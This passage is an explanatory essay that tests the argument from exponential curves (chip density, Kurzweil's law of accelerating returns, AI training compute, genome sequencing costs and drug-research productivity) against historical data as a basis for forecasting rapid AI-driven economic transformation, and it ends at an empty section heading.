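# Exponential technology trends as evidence for rapid economic transformation by AI

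## The argument from exponential curves

Some investors, futurists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI to transform most of the economy within about a decade. Much of their case rests on charts showing computer chips, DNA sequencing, batteries and AI systems improving at a roughly constant annual percentage rate for years or decades. If these trends continue, a few years will bring as much change as generations once did. Critics reply that such trends slow, often track the wrong quantity, or have little bearing on AI or economic output.

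Nearly all the AI discussed here is deep learning. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, so nobody writes the system's rules by hand. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each number would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with another example. A language model such as those behind ChatGPT first learns this way to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents, and further training turns it into a usable assistant. Networks have generally performed better when developers trained them on more data and with more calculations. Forecasters therefore track training compute, the total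 number of calculations used to train a model. Training compute is also the clearest link between AI and the older curves, because developers can buy more of it as chips get cheaper.

### Exponential growth, experience curves and ceilings

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. With a doubling time of two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years and 1,024-fold in twenty. On an ordinary chart, this growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Most charts in this debate use a logarithmic scale, and it is very tempting to extend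 a straight line into the future.

Progress can also be charted against cumulative production instead of time. Under the experience curve, or Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, five doublings bring the cost down to 0.8⁵, or about a third of where it began. The law dates from 1936, and Fortune (2023) reported that the investment firm ARK Invest bases much of its forecasting on it. Wright's law yields an exponential fall over time only while cumulative production grows exponentially. If that growth slows, the cost curve can flatten even though the law still holds. In the 20% example, costs fall 20% a year while cumulative production doubles every year, but only about 4% a year once a doubling takes five years.

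Growth in a finite world also tends to meet a ceiling. An S-shaped curve (the standard version is called logistic or sigmoid) starts out exponential, grows by the most per unit of time at its inflection point, then slows and levels off. With a ceiling K, the standard formula is K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)). The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every two years.

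| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After ten years the three curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in many measurements of technology. After thirty years the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. A forecaster could not have identified the curve from the first decade of data, and would have to learn about the ceiling from something else, such as physics or budgets. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 delays the inflection point by only about seven years, from about year 20 to about year 27.

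### Four premises and two conclusions

The argument from exponential curves has four premises:

1. Several important technologies have improved exponentially, in performance or in cost.
2. They will go on doing so for as long as the forecast requires.
3. They speed up AI and each other, so that together they advance faster than each would alone. This is the convergence claim.
4. Better technology soon becomes economic output.

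People draw two conclusions from these premises, and the two are easy to confuse. One is that AI will progress faster than its present trend. Continued exponential growth would only keep AI on that trend, and the convergence claim supplies the reason to expect a speedup, so this conclusion needs the first three premises. It also requires other technologies to speed up AI, as faster chips do. A gene-sequencing company that uses AI to read its data may benefit enormously without doing anything to advance AI.

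The other conclusion, that the economy will soon be transformed, requires premise 4 as well as the others, because AI could improve on schedule for ten years while most firms went on working much as before. The forecast also depends on timing. If AI raised output only after forty years, the technology would have proved useful, but the prediction that it would transform the economy soon would still be wrong.

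### Who makes the argument

The best-known popular version of this argument comes from Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, and the writer Steven Kotler. In *We Are as Gods* (2026), they define an exponential technology as any that "doubles in performance while dropping in price on a regular basis". They argue that once a technology becomes digital, it gets a "piggyback ride" on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip. In their account, each doubling in computing power leads to a doubling in what the technology can do, and the improved technology then helps to improve computing. They expect the rate of acceleration itself to rise when several such technologies combine, which they call "converging exponentials".

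Diamandis and Kotler's leading example is the PRIMA implant, a two-millimetre chip with nearly four hundred light-powered pixels that takes over from dead cells in the retina. Glasses with a camera project images onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the chip turns into electrical signals for the surviving neurons. They report a trial in which the average vision of 32 people with failing sight improved from 20/450 to 20/160. They place the implant at the intersection of computing, AI, nanoscale electronics and materials science, which is a fair account of what the device needs. But neither this example nor a longer list of remarkable devices would show whether any of the four fields improved faster because of the other three, which is what the convergence claim asserts.

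The book is also imprecise about which quantity is growing. Diamandis and Kotler write that Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of integrated circuits on a chip was doubling every eighteen months, but Moore counted components on a single integrated circuit and said they were doubling every year. They also claim that "computational power" grew tenfold annually between 2012 and 2022, without distinguishing a chip's performance from the total computing that companies devote to AI. A company can increase its total computing by buying more chips, even if chips don't get faster.

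Diamandis and Kotler have made bolder claims about the economy. The publisher's description of their book *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) promises more wealth in the next decade than in the past hundred years. If output grew 3% a year over the past century, matching the century's whole rise in annual output within ten years would take growth of about 7% a year. If "wealth" means the sum of everything people produced in those hundred years, the required rate is just over 20%. Strategic Finance reported that the book also relied on other people's curves, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that the next hundred years will bring 20,000 years of technological change, and "Rose's law", which holds that the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, doubles every year.

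ARK Invest, the American firm run by Cathie Wood, makes the argument to investors, and it sells funds that invest in the technologies concerned. Its research director set out the case in *Disruptive Innovation* (Winton 2019), which names five "innovation platforms": AI, DNA sequencing, robotics, energy storage and blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Winton compared them with what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread across most of the economy and make further inventions possible. To estimate their effect, he gave every technology since the steam engine the same 35-year curve, which starts with a drag on productivity, then rises, then fades. He scaled each curve by the share of economic historians who count the technology as general-purpose, and added the curves up. The total peaks around 2028, at three times the height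 of any earlier wave.

Historians have not yet scored the new technologies, so Winton used the scores he expected future historians to give, including 7 out of 10 for blockchain and 6 for neural networks. He acknowledged that using a single curve for all technologies was "an obvious weakness", and that economists have trouble measuring the productivity effect of general-purpose technologies at all. His total is the sum of the technologies' separate effects. It is large because many of those effects happen to peak together, and it does not depend on any technology increasing the effect of another.

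ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023* (2023) goes further and describes "super-exponential growth", which usually means growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration* (2026), Winton calls AI the "central dynamo" that speeds up all five platforms, and he describes ARK's scores for how far each technology is likely to "catalyze" growth in another. He reports that the density of the network of these links rose 35% in a year. The scores record ARK's expectations, so the rise shows ARK's growing confidence in convergence rather than measuring convergence itself. Much of the help also goes from AI to the other technologies. Winton's main example of another technology helping AI is reusable rockets, which could carry solar-powered data centres into orbit and so provide more computing. ARK uses this analysis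 to forecast real growth of more than 7% a year in the second half of the 2020s.

Winton leaves out quantum computing. He argues that its progress has been "modest" because Google, which he treats as the leader, has only doubled its qubits over four years. Diamandis and Kotler had relied on a doubling every year. So even people who find the general argument convincing disagree about which curves belong in it.

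Jurgens and Bheemaiah (2025) make a milder version of the argument in *Rhythms of innovation*, a signed article on the World Economic Forum's website. They describe technologies that combine into new solutions, converge into unified systems and compound into faster progress, a pattern they take from a study of American patents from 1790 to 2010 by Hyejin Youn and her colleagues. The Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) applies the same scheme to eight fields, including AI, robotics, engineering biology and quantum technology. Jurgens and Bheemaiah give no dates or growth rates, so a reader could accept that inventions build on one another and still expect the economy to grow at its usual pace.

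### The main objections

Critics dispute the claim that the technologies have improved exponentially. They object that forecasters choose what to chart, and that the number of components or qubits can rise rapidly while the machine's usefulness lags far behind. They also dispute the claim that the growth will continue, pointing to limits that the early part of a curve does not reveal.

The convergence claim is hard to support because, as the PRIMA implant illustrates, it is easier to document that one technology uses another than to show that this changes how fast either develops.

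The usual objection is that gains in output will be delayed because firms must first reorganize their work around a new technology. Proponents concede much of this. Winton notes that electrification held the American economy back for more than a decade before factories saw the gains of the 1920s. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026) says the biggest barriers to wider use now lie in connecting AI and other digital tools with real-world operations, rather than in individual breakthroughs.

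### The narrower argument from AI's own trends

Many AI forecasters extend trends in AI alone, without using trends in genomes, batteries or blockchains. These AI trends include training compute and the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Some of these forecasters conclude from such trends that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, will arrive within roughly ten years. Such forecasts are called short timelines.

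This argument requires only one technology to have improved exponentially and to keep doing so. It doesn't require convergence between fields, although some versions include a feedback loop within AI, where AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. It adds the assumption that the measured quantity tracks the ability that matters, so that a model that completes day-long test tasks can also do a day's work in an office or a laboratory. To conclude that capable AI will rapidly transform the economy, it must still assume that economic output will rise soon after AI becomes capable.

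The two arguments can therefore fail independently. If blockchain turned out to have little economic value, ARK's total would shrink, but a forecast based on time horizons would not change. Rapid progress in AI is also not evidence that DNA sequencing or solar panels helped cause it. The older technologies still matter to the narrower argument because they show how often a straight line through one decade of data has predicted the next decade.

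## Computer chips and Kurzweil's forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to predict how integrated circuits (pieces of silicon that each carry a whole electronic circuit) would develop over the next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, when he expected a chip to hold 65,000 components. Sixteen yearly doublings from a single component in 1959 give almost exactly that number. Moore's law therefore began as five years of data extended over the following eleven. Moore was fairly careful about the forecast. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reprints the central passage of his *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), where he calls the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain"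 but sees no reason for it to change for at least ten years.

Moore's trend line tracked the rising number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of packaging over more of them, but beyond some point defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, the version most people now call Moore's law. Chip makers planned their products around it, so it was partly a target and partly a forecast.

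Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's calculating) on a chip would double about every two years, held for decades. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That makes 25 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years. But the H100 also has nearly seventy times the area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Intel acknowledged in 2015 that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years.

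### When clock speeds stopped rising

For three decades, smaller transistors were faster. A smaller transistor needed less voltage, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip and switch them more often without the chip getting hotter. Intel's 4004 ran at less than a million cycles a second in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, or 3.8 gigahertz. Then engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and a faster clock would have overheated the chip. Intel cancelled a planned four-gigahertz Pentium that year. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors peak at around six gigahertz, which means clock speeds have less than doubled since 2004, after rising 5,000-fold in the previous 33 years.

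Transistor counts still kept growing, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if parts of it can run at the same time. If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, adding cores can't make the program more than ten times faster. Much everyday software therefore gained little, but neural networks benefited greatly because most of their arithmetic consists of independent multiplications, which a graphics chip with thousands of small cores can do simultaneously.

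In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) took Moore's law to be about speed. He wrote that each two-year doubling of transistors also made the circuits twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled. A forecast of speed based on this reading would have gone wrong within a few years of 2000, though the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

### More researchers for each doubling

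Steady growth in chip density has also required increasing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It then treats the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. The growth rate stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers behind each doubling rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, so the productivity of each must have fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year, which means the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to maintain the growth rate.

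"Harder to find" may not be the right description. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from an American economic think tank, objects that it is strange to treat exponential growth as normal. Chips had become some 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so there was little reason to expect it to take no more people than the first. Measured by components added, researchers had become vastly more productive.

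Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a forecaster who extends the straight line is measuring progress in percentages. In percentage terms, growth was steady because research effort grew quickly. If the industry had stopped adding researchers and their productivity had kept falling at the same pace, a doubling that took two years would have taken about four years a decade later and about eight a decade after that. A chart of transistor counts doesn't show this risk because it omits the number of researchers.

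### Kurzweil's law, step by step

In 2001, Ray Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when he thought transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. His own law describes a longer trend, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. He plotted this number for 49 machines, starting with the electromechanical devices that processed the 1890 American census.

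Kurzweil argues that progress in computing compounds because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each improvement makes the next one easier. Any single approach eventually reaches its limits, and he accepts that Moore's law is an S-shaped curve, but he argues that a new approach takes over each time. Electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to follow. Together, these successive S-shaped curves can look exponential over a long period. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had grown a trillion-fold over a century, and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars had visibly affected the trend. That growth is equivalent to a doubling about every two and a half years.

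He also claims that the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. On his figures the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and about one year by 2001. His explanation is that better computers attract more money, which speeds up their improvement. His model has computing power per dollar rise in proportion to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grow according to

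dW/dt = k × N × W,

where N is spending on computation and k is a constant. If N stays the same, W grows exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of W, and Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth. (The final formula in his essay has time squared in the exponent, which is slower than that, but the equations do lead to a double exponential.)

The model's weak point is its constant k, which implies that the same resources always add the same percentage to knowledge, however much people already know. Bloom and colleagues found that the doubling time for chips hardly changed while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If researchers stand in for N, the model predicts that the doubling time should have fallen from two years to about six weeks. The comparison is loose because Kurzweil's N is money spent on computing, but research money probably has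 the same problem.

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century comes from a similar assumption, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the rate in the year 2000 add up to about 20,000 years. This sum applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is about 15,000 years. A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", so no measurement could confirm or refute either number.

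Kurzweil linked falling computing prices to AI by estimating how much computation the brain performs. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He pointed out that even a large error in the estimate would move the date by only a few years. This is true if computing power per dollar doubles annually, since a tenfold underestimate would then delay the date by a little over three years.

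By 2023, hardware was well behind Kurzweil's forecast. A thousand dollars in 2001 was worth roughly $1,700 in 2023, about the price of Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card. The card performs about 83 trillion standard calculations per second, roughly 1/240 of Kurzweil's figure. It is about eight times faster when using lower-precision arithmetic, which is often precise enough for neural networks, but that is still only a thirtieth of his figure. Progress also didn't accelerate as predicted. Kurzweil's fitted curve has computing power per dollar growing 1.8-fold a year in 2000 and 2.1-fold a year in 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips have recently improved about 1.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every two years.

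Kurzweil always thought that human-level AI would need the right software as well as powerful hardware. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain, which scientists would scan in increasing detail, eventually using blood-cell-sized robots travelling through its capillaries. In his 1999 and 2005 books, he forecast human-level AI for 2029.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the point when machine intelligence makes change too fast for unaided humans to follow, which he expects in 2045. AI Impacts summarizes Allen and Greaves's reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and developers could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific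 detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience would have to speed up massively.

They had a general reason for doubting that acceleration, which they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, which makes its structure harder to understand. Conceptual breakthroughs in science come irregularly, even though chips might improve on a timetable.

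Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer such objections. On software, he cited a benchmark planning problem in linear programming that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain's complexity has an upper bound, because its design has to fit inside the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that much of the brain's apparent variety must come from repeating simpler patterns.

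The genome argument is weaker than it looks because the genome's 50 million bytes hold instructions for growing a brain that can learn, and they don't limit what that brain later learns. A newborn cannot do physics, and adults gain their knowledge through years of experience. The linear programming example does show that software can improve quickly, but mathematicians had already defined that problem exactly, and nobody had done the same for intelligence.

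Later events did not fit either side's argument very well. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would not accelerate as Kurzweil hoped, but developers built capable AI from scratch without that acceleration. They trained large neural networks on text and let the training process find the "software", much of which they still do not understand. Kurzweil had listed something like this in 2001, when he imagined computers learning to read and then working through the world's literature, though he thought copying the brain was the more compelling route. The complexity brake holds up better as a claim about research in general. The rising number of researchers needed for each doubling looks very much like such a brake, which the chip industry overcame for decades by increasing its research effort.

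### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave dates for many of its predictions, so other people can check them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book as one of five case studies. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86%. Independent volunteers judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong.

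The predictions for 2019 did much worse. The organiser of that exercise divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, producing more than 3,000 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the totals:

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
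| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Some of Kurzweil's clearest failures were predictions about virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. He did better in predicting that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did.

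Much of the gap between his score and the volunteers' depends on how the predictions were marked. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an online account of the 2009 exercise, noted that the two sides divided the text into predictions differently. They may also have disagreed about whether "X is Y" means that X is always, usually or occasionally Y. Someone who requires every part of a compound prediction to come true will give a far lower mark than someone who grades each sentence. The volunteers were also self-selected. Nobody scored another futurist by the same method, so a quarter right after twenty years may be better than most people would have managed. Still, the drop from about half to a quarter is large, and 2029 is thirty years after the book's publication.

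Yet Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much more plausible now than it did when Allen and Greaves were writing. AI systems hold long conversations, write working software and prove new theorems. Some of the people building them expect AI to match human experts across most intellectual work within a few years, while other researchers expect that to take decades. Whether the forecast proves right also depends heavily on the test used. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges could not reliably tell it from a person in conversation. The test is demanding, since each judge gets two hours with each candidate, but a machine could pass it and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

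If Kurzweil's date turns out to be right, it will be weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. The amount of computing that $1,000 buys fell far behind his schedule, and AI advanced anyway largely because companies spent millions, and then billions, of dollars on computing.

### What the growth of training compute consists of

Epoch AI's figures suggest that most of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending. Training compute for the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold. A developer with a fixed hardware budget and a fixed training time would have got only the 1.4-fold growth. The remaining factor of about 3.6 a year (5 divided by 1.4) came mostly from buying or renting more chips and running them for longer.

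| Source of growth | Per year | Over five years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips for the money | 1.4× | 5.4× | 2.1 years |
| More spending and longer runs | 3.6× | 580× | 6.5 months |
| Total training compute | 5× | 3,125× | 5.2 months |

The split is approximate. Estimates of chip improvement depend on which chips are compared and the kind of arithmetic they perform, but a figure of 1.3 would only raise the remainder to about 3.8. The remainder also includes any gains from keeping the chips busier during training. The table does not include improvements in the training method, which produce a better model from the same number of calculations.

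Progress in chips, the part of the trend that resembles Moore's law, accounts for only a small share of the growth in training compute. If budgets and training times stopped growing, better chips alone would take almost five years to deliver the increase that developers have been getting in one year.

Longer training runs can add to the growth in compute only for a limited time. A developer who trains one model for several years will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that runs beyond about 15 months would rarely make sense. Extending a run from three months to twelve multiplies compute by four once, which is only slightly more than one year of the 3.6-fold growth.

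The remaining factor is spending. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on hardware for a training run and multiplies that amount by 3.6 every year. It would need about $46 billion after three years, $580 billion after five, and $26 trillion after eight, which is close to the annual output of the United States. Investors might pay for the first few increases if each new model earned enough, but the last would be impossible however capable the models were.

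Shortages of electricity and chips may limit the growth of AI computing before a shortage of money does. The chips need electricity, and a new power station takes more than a year to order and build. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the electricity industry, projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 if growth continued. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Very few factories make the most advanced chips or the fast memory they need, and new factories take years to build.

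In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how far training could grow given these limits, the supply of training data, and the delays that arise when huge numbers of chips exchange results. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. This is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If training compute grew fivefold a year from that release, it would reach the limit around the end of 2028. If it grew fourfold a year, it would reach the limit in late 2029.

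The estimate is uncertain, and builders have strong reasons to find ways round each obstacle. Training compute would still grow after that point, but only as fast as chips improve and companies can add power stations, factories and revenue. None of these has ever grown 3.6-fold a year for long.

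## DNA sequencing

The cost of sequencing DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of its bases, the four chemical units (A, C, G and T) that carry genetic information. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports from the laboratories it pays to sequence genomes, and its chart of the results often appears in talks on exponential technology. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the figures behind the chart.

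| Date | Cost per human genome | Average yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | 95% |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 72% |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 37% |
| May 2022 | about $540 | 12% |

Costs fell by an average of 35% a year until October 2007, 82% a year over the next four years, and 22% a year from then until May 2022, when the series ends. The last figure is 0.6 cents per million bases, multiplied by 3 billion bases read 30 times over. (The published table of costs per genome has $562 for that month, but its rows after 2015 seem to run about nine months late.)

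NHGRI calculates all these costs by multiplying the average cost of raw sequence, from any organism, by the amount a human genome would need. These figures leave out the cost of quality control, assembling the fragments and interpreting the result. The calculated cost in October 2005 was $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is about as large as the human genome and was published that year, had cost about $30 million, partly because the work began when sequencing was more expensive.

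Companies now quote lower prices. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, put the price of sequencing a genome at around $200. Front Line Genomics reports that Element Biosciences, a smaller rival, announced a machine in February 2026 that the company says can sequence a genome for $100. Illumina's figure is based on its list price for a set amount of data, whereas NHGRI's figures include labour, equipment and overheads, so the new prices aren't a continuation of NHGRI's series.

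### Why the cost collapsed in 2008

Until October 2007, NHGRI's figures came from Sanger sequencing, the method used for the first human genome. A laboratory makes many copies of a DNA fragment that stop at random points, each with a coloured dye marking its last base. It then sorts the copies by length in a thin glass tube, so the colours emerge in the order of the bases. Each tube reads one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time. From January 2008, the figures came from "next-generation" machines. The most successful design fixes millions of fragments to a glass surface, builds a matching strand on each fragment simultaneously, and photographs the surface after adding each base.

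The cost of raw sequence fell 104-fold in a year, from $397 to $3.81 per million bases. The cost of a genome fell only 21-fold because the new machines read much shorter fragments, so laboratories had to cover each part of the genome 30 times instead of six to piece it together. They could use short fragments only because they already had a finished human genome as a guide. The switch to next-generation machines looks more sudden on the chart than it was, because the machines first appeared in 2005 but NHGRI left them out of the series until January 2008.

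A smaller drop followed in 2015. The cost had hardly changed between April 2012 ($5,901) and October 2014 ($5,731), then fell 70% in six months when laboratories adopted Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used much the same chemistry on a far larger scale.

A constant-rate trend line from the first point to the last falls 44% a year, which matches none of the periods in the table, and in 2011 it is 34 times the actual cost. Extrapolating at the time would have been no more accurate. Extending the trend of the first six years to 2022 gives about $14,000 per genome, while extending that of the four steep years gives about a hundredth of a cent.

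The experience curve fits better than a constant annual rate of decline. The cumulative output of NHGRI's laboratories grew about 870-fold in the four steep years, and the cost of a genome halved with each doubling. Over the following decade the cost fell 39% per doubling, so the rate per doubling changed much less than the annual rate, which dropped from 82% to 22%. But the good fit doesn't show that experience caused the savings. The laboratories' funding shrank during the steep years, so they produced more sequence because sequencing had become cheaper. A forecaster using the curve in 2007 would also have had to predict the growth in output, which depended on the new machines.

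### ARK's million-fold fall

Winton wrote in May 2019 that sequencing costs had fallen "more than a million-fold" in 15 years. According to NHGRI, sequencing a genome cost $20.4 million in April 2004. Its two tables imply a cost of either about $600 or about $1,500 for May 2019, so the cost fell between 14,000-fold and 34,000-fold. The cost of raw sequence fell further, by about 160,000-fold, still well short of a million.

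A million-fold drop in cost would require a starting cost between $600 million and $1.5 billion. NHGRI estimates that the first human genome sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The United States spent $2.7 billion on the whole Human Genome Project, but that also paid for mapping, work on other organisms and research on ethics. Winton's figure is therefore roughly right if it compares the first genome with a routine one in 2019. It is far too high as a measure of how much cheaper the same task became, because NHGRI estimates that a second genome of the same kind would have cost only about $50 million in 2003.

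### What doctors expected from cheap genomes

Around 2000, Francis Collins, then director of the National Human Genome Research Institute, forecast that a complete genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reviewed his forecasts in 2021 and noted that Illumina had claimed to reach that price in 2014, about 16 years earlier than he expected. Collins was too optimistic, however, about how medicine would use genome sequencing.

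In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian thought predictive tests for many common conditions were likely by 2010. By 2020, they expected doctors to check patients' genes routinely before prescribing many drugs, and new gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness to be reaching the market. They also thought every tumour would probably get a molecular profile to guide its treatment.

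The cancer forecast came closest to being right. Oncologists now routinely choose drugs based on the mutations in a tumour, though suitable drugs exist for only some of those mutations. Genetic testing before a prescription was still "relatively rare" in 2021, according to Mary Relling, a pharmacist at a children's hospital that does such testing. The forecasts for common diseases were the least accurate. *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010) described geneticists as "almost back to square one" in knowing where to look for the causes. Collins said the same year that most people's medical care had probably not changed yet and that most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away (reported by HealthDay).

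The main limit on the medical use of cheap sequencing was biological. Collins and his co-authors wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. Later studies linked type 2 diabetes to variants at hundreds of places in the genome, most of which change a person's risk only slightly. Even with cheap sequencing, doctors can therefore predict only roughly who will fall ill, and researchers still have to find out which protein a drug should act on.

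### Eroom's law

Drug research became less productive while sequencing became cheaper. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a decline of about a hundredfold over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backward). They suggested several causes: new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, and companies overestimate what large-scale laboratory screening can find. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarizes their paper.

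The decline seems to have paused around 2010, but sources disagree about how much has improved since then. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes a modest rise in approvals per research dollar, but also fewer eligible patients for each new drug. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, puts research costs at more than $3.5 billion per new drug and finds that the industry's problems continue despite some stabilization. According to Deloitte, the average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. It estimates the industry's 2025 return on research at 7.0%, or 2.9% without the new diabetes and obesity drugs such as Ozempic. Because the recovery depends so heavily on one class of drugs, it is poor evidence that cheap genome sequencing has made research more productive.

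The number of new drugs has not risen much either. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* puts American approvals at around 50 a year. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by 9 October, so this year's total may be somewhat higher.

Genetics does help companies choose what to work on. Eric Minikel and his colleagues found in 2024 that drugs whose targets were supported by human genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as drugs without that support. But even cheaper sequencing would now save drug companies very little. If a company sequences the genomes of 10,000 patients at $540 each while developing a drug that costs $2.67 billion, the sequencing costs $5.4 million. Cutting the price to $100 per genome would save $4.4 million, less than 0.2% of the total. Nearly all the money goes on other laboratory work, failed candidates, and trials. The slowest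 stages, which economists call "weak links", determine when a drug arrives.

Covid-19 vaccines are probably the best example of the benefits of fast sequencing, but even they spent most of their development in trials. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorized it that December, after a testing programme that governments had paid to speed up.

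### Genomes as training data

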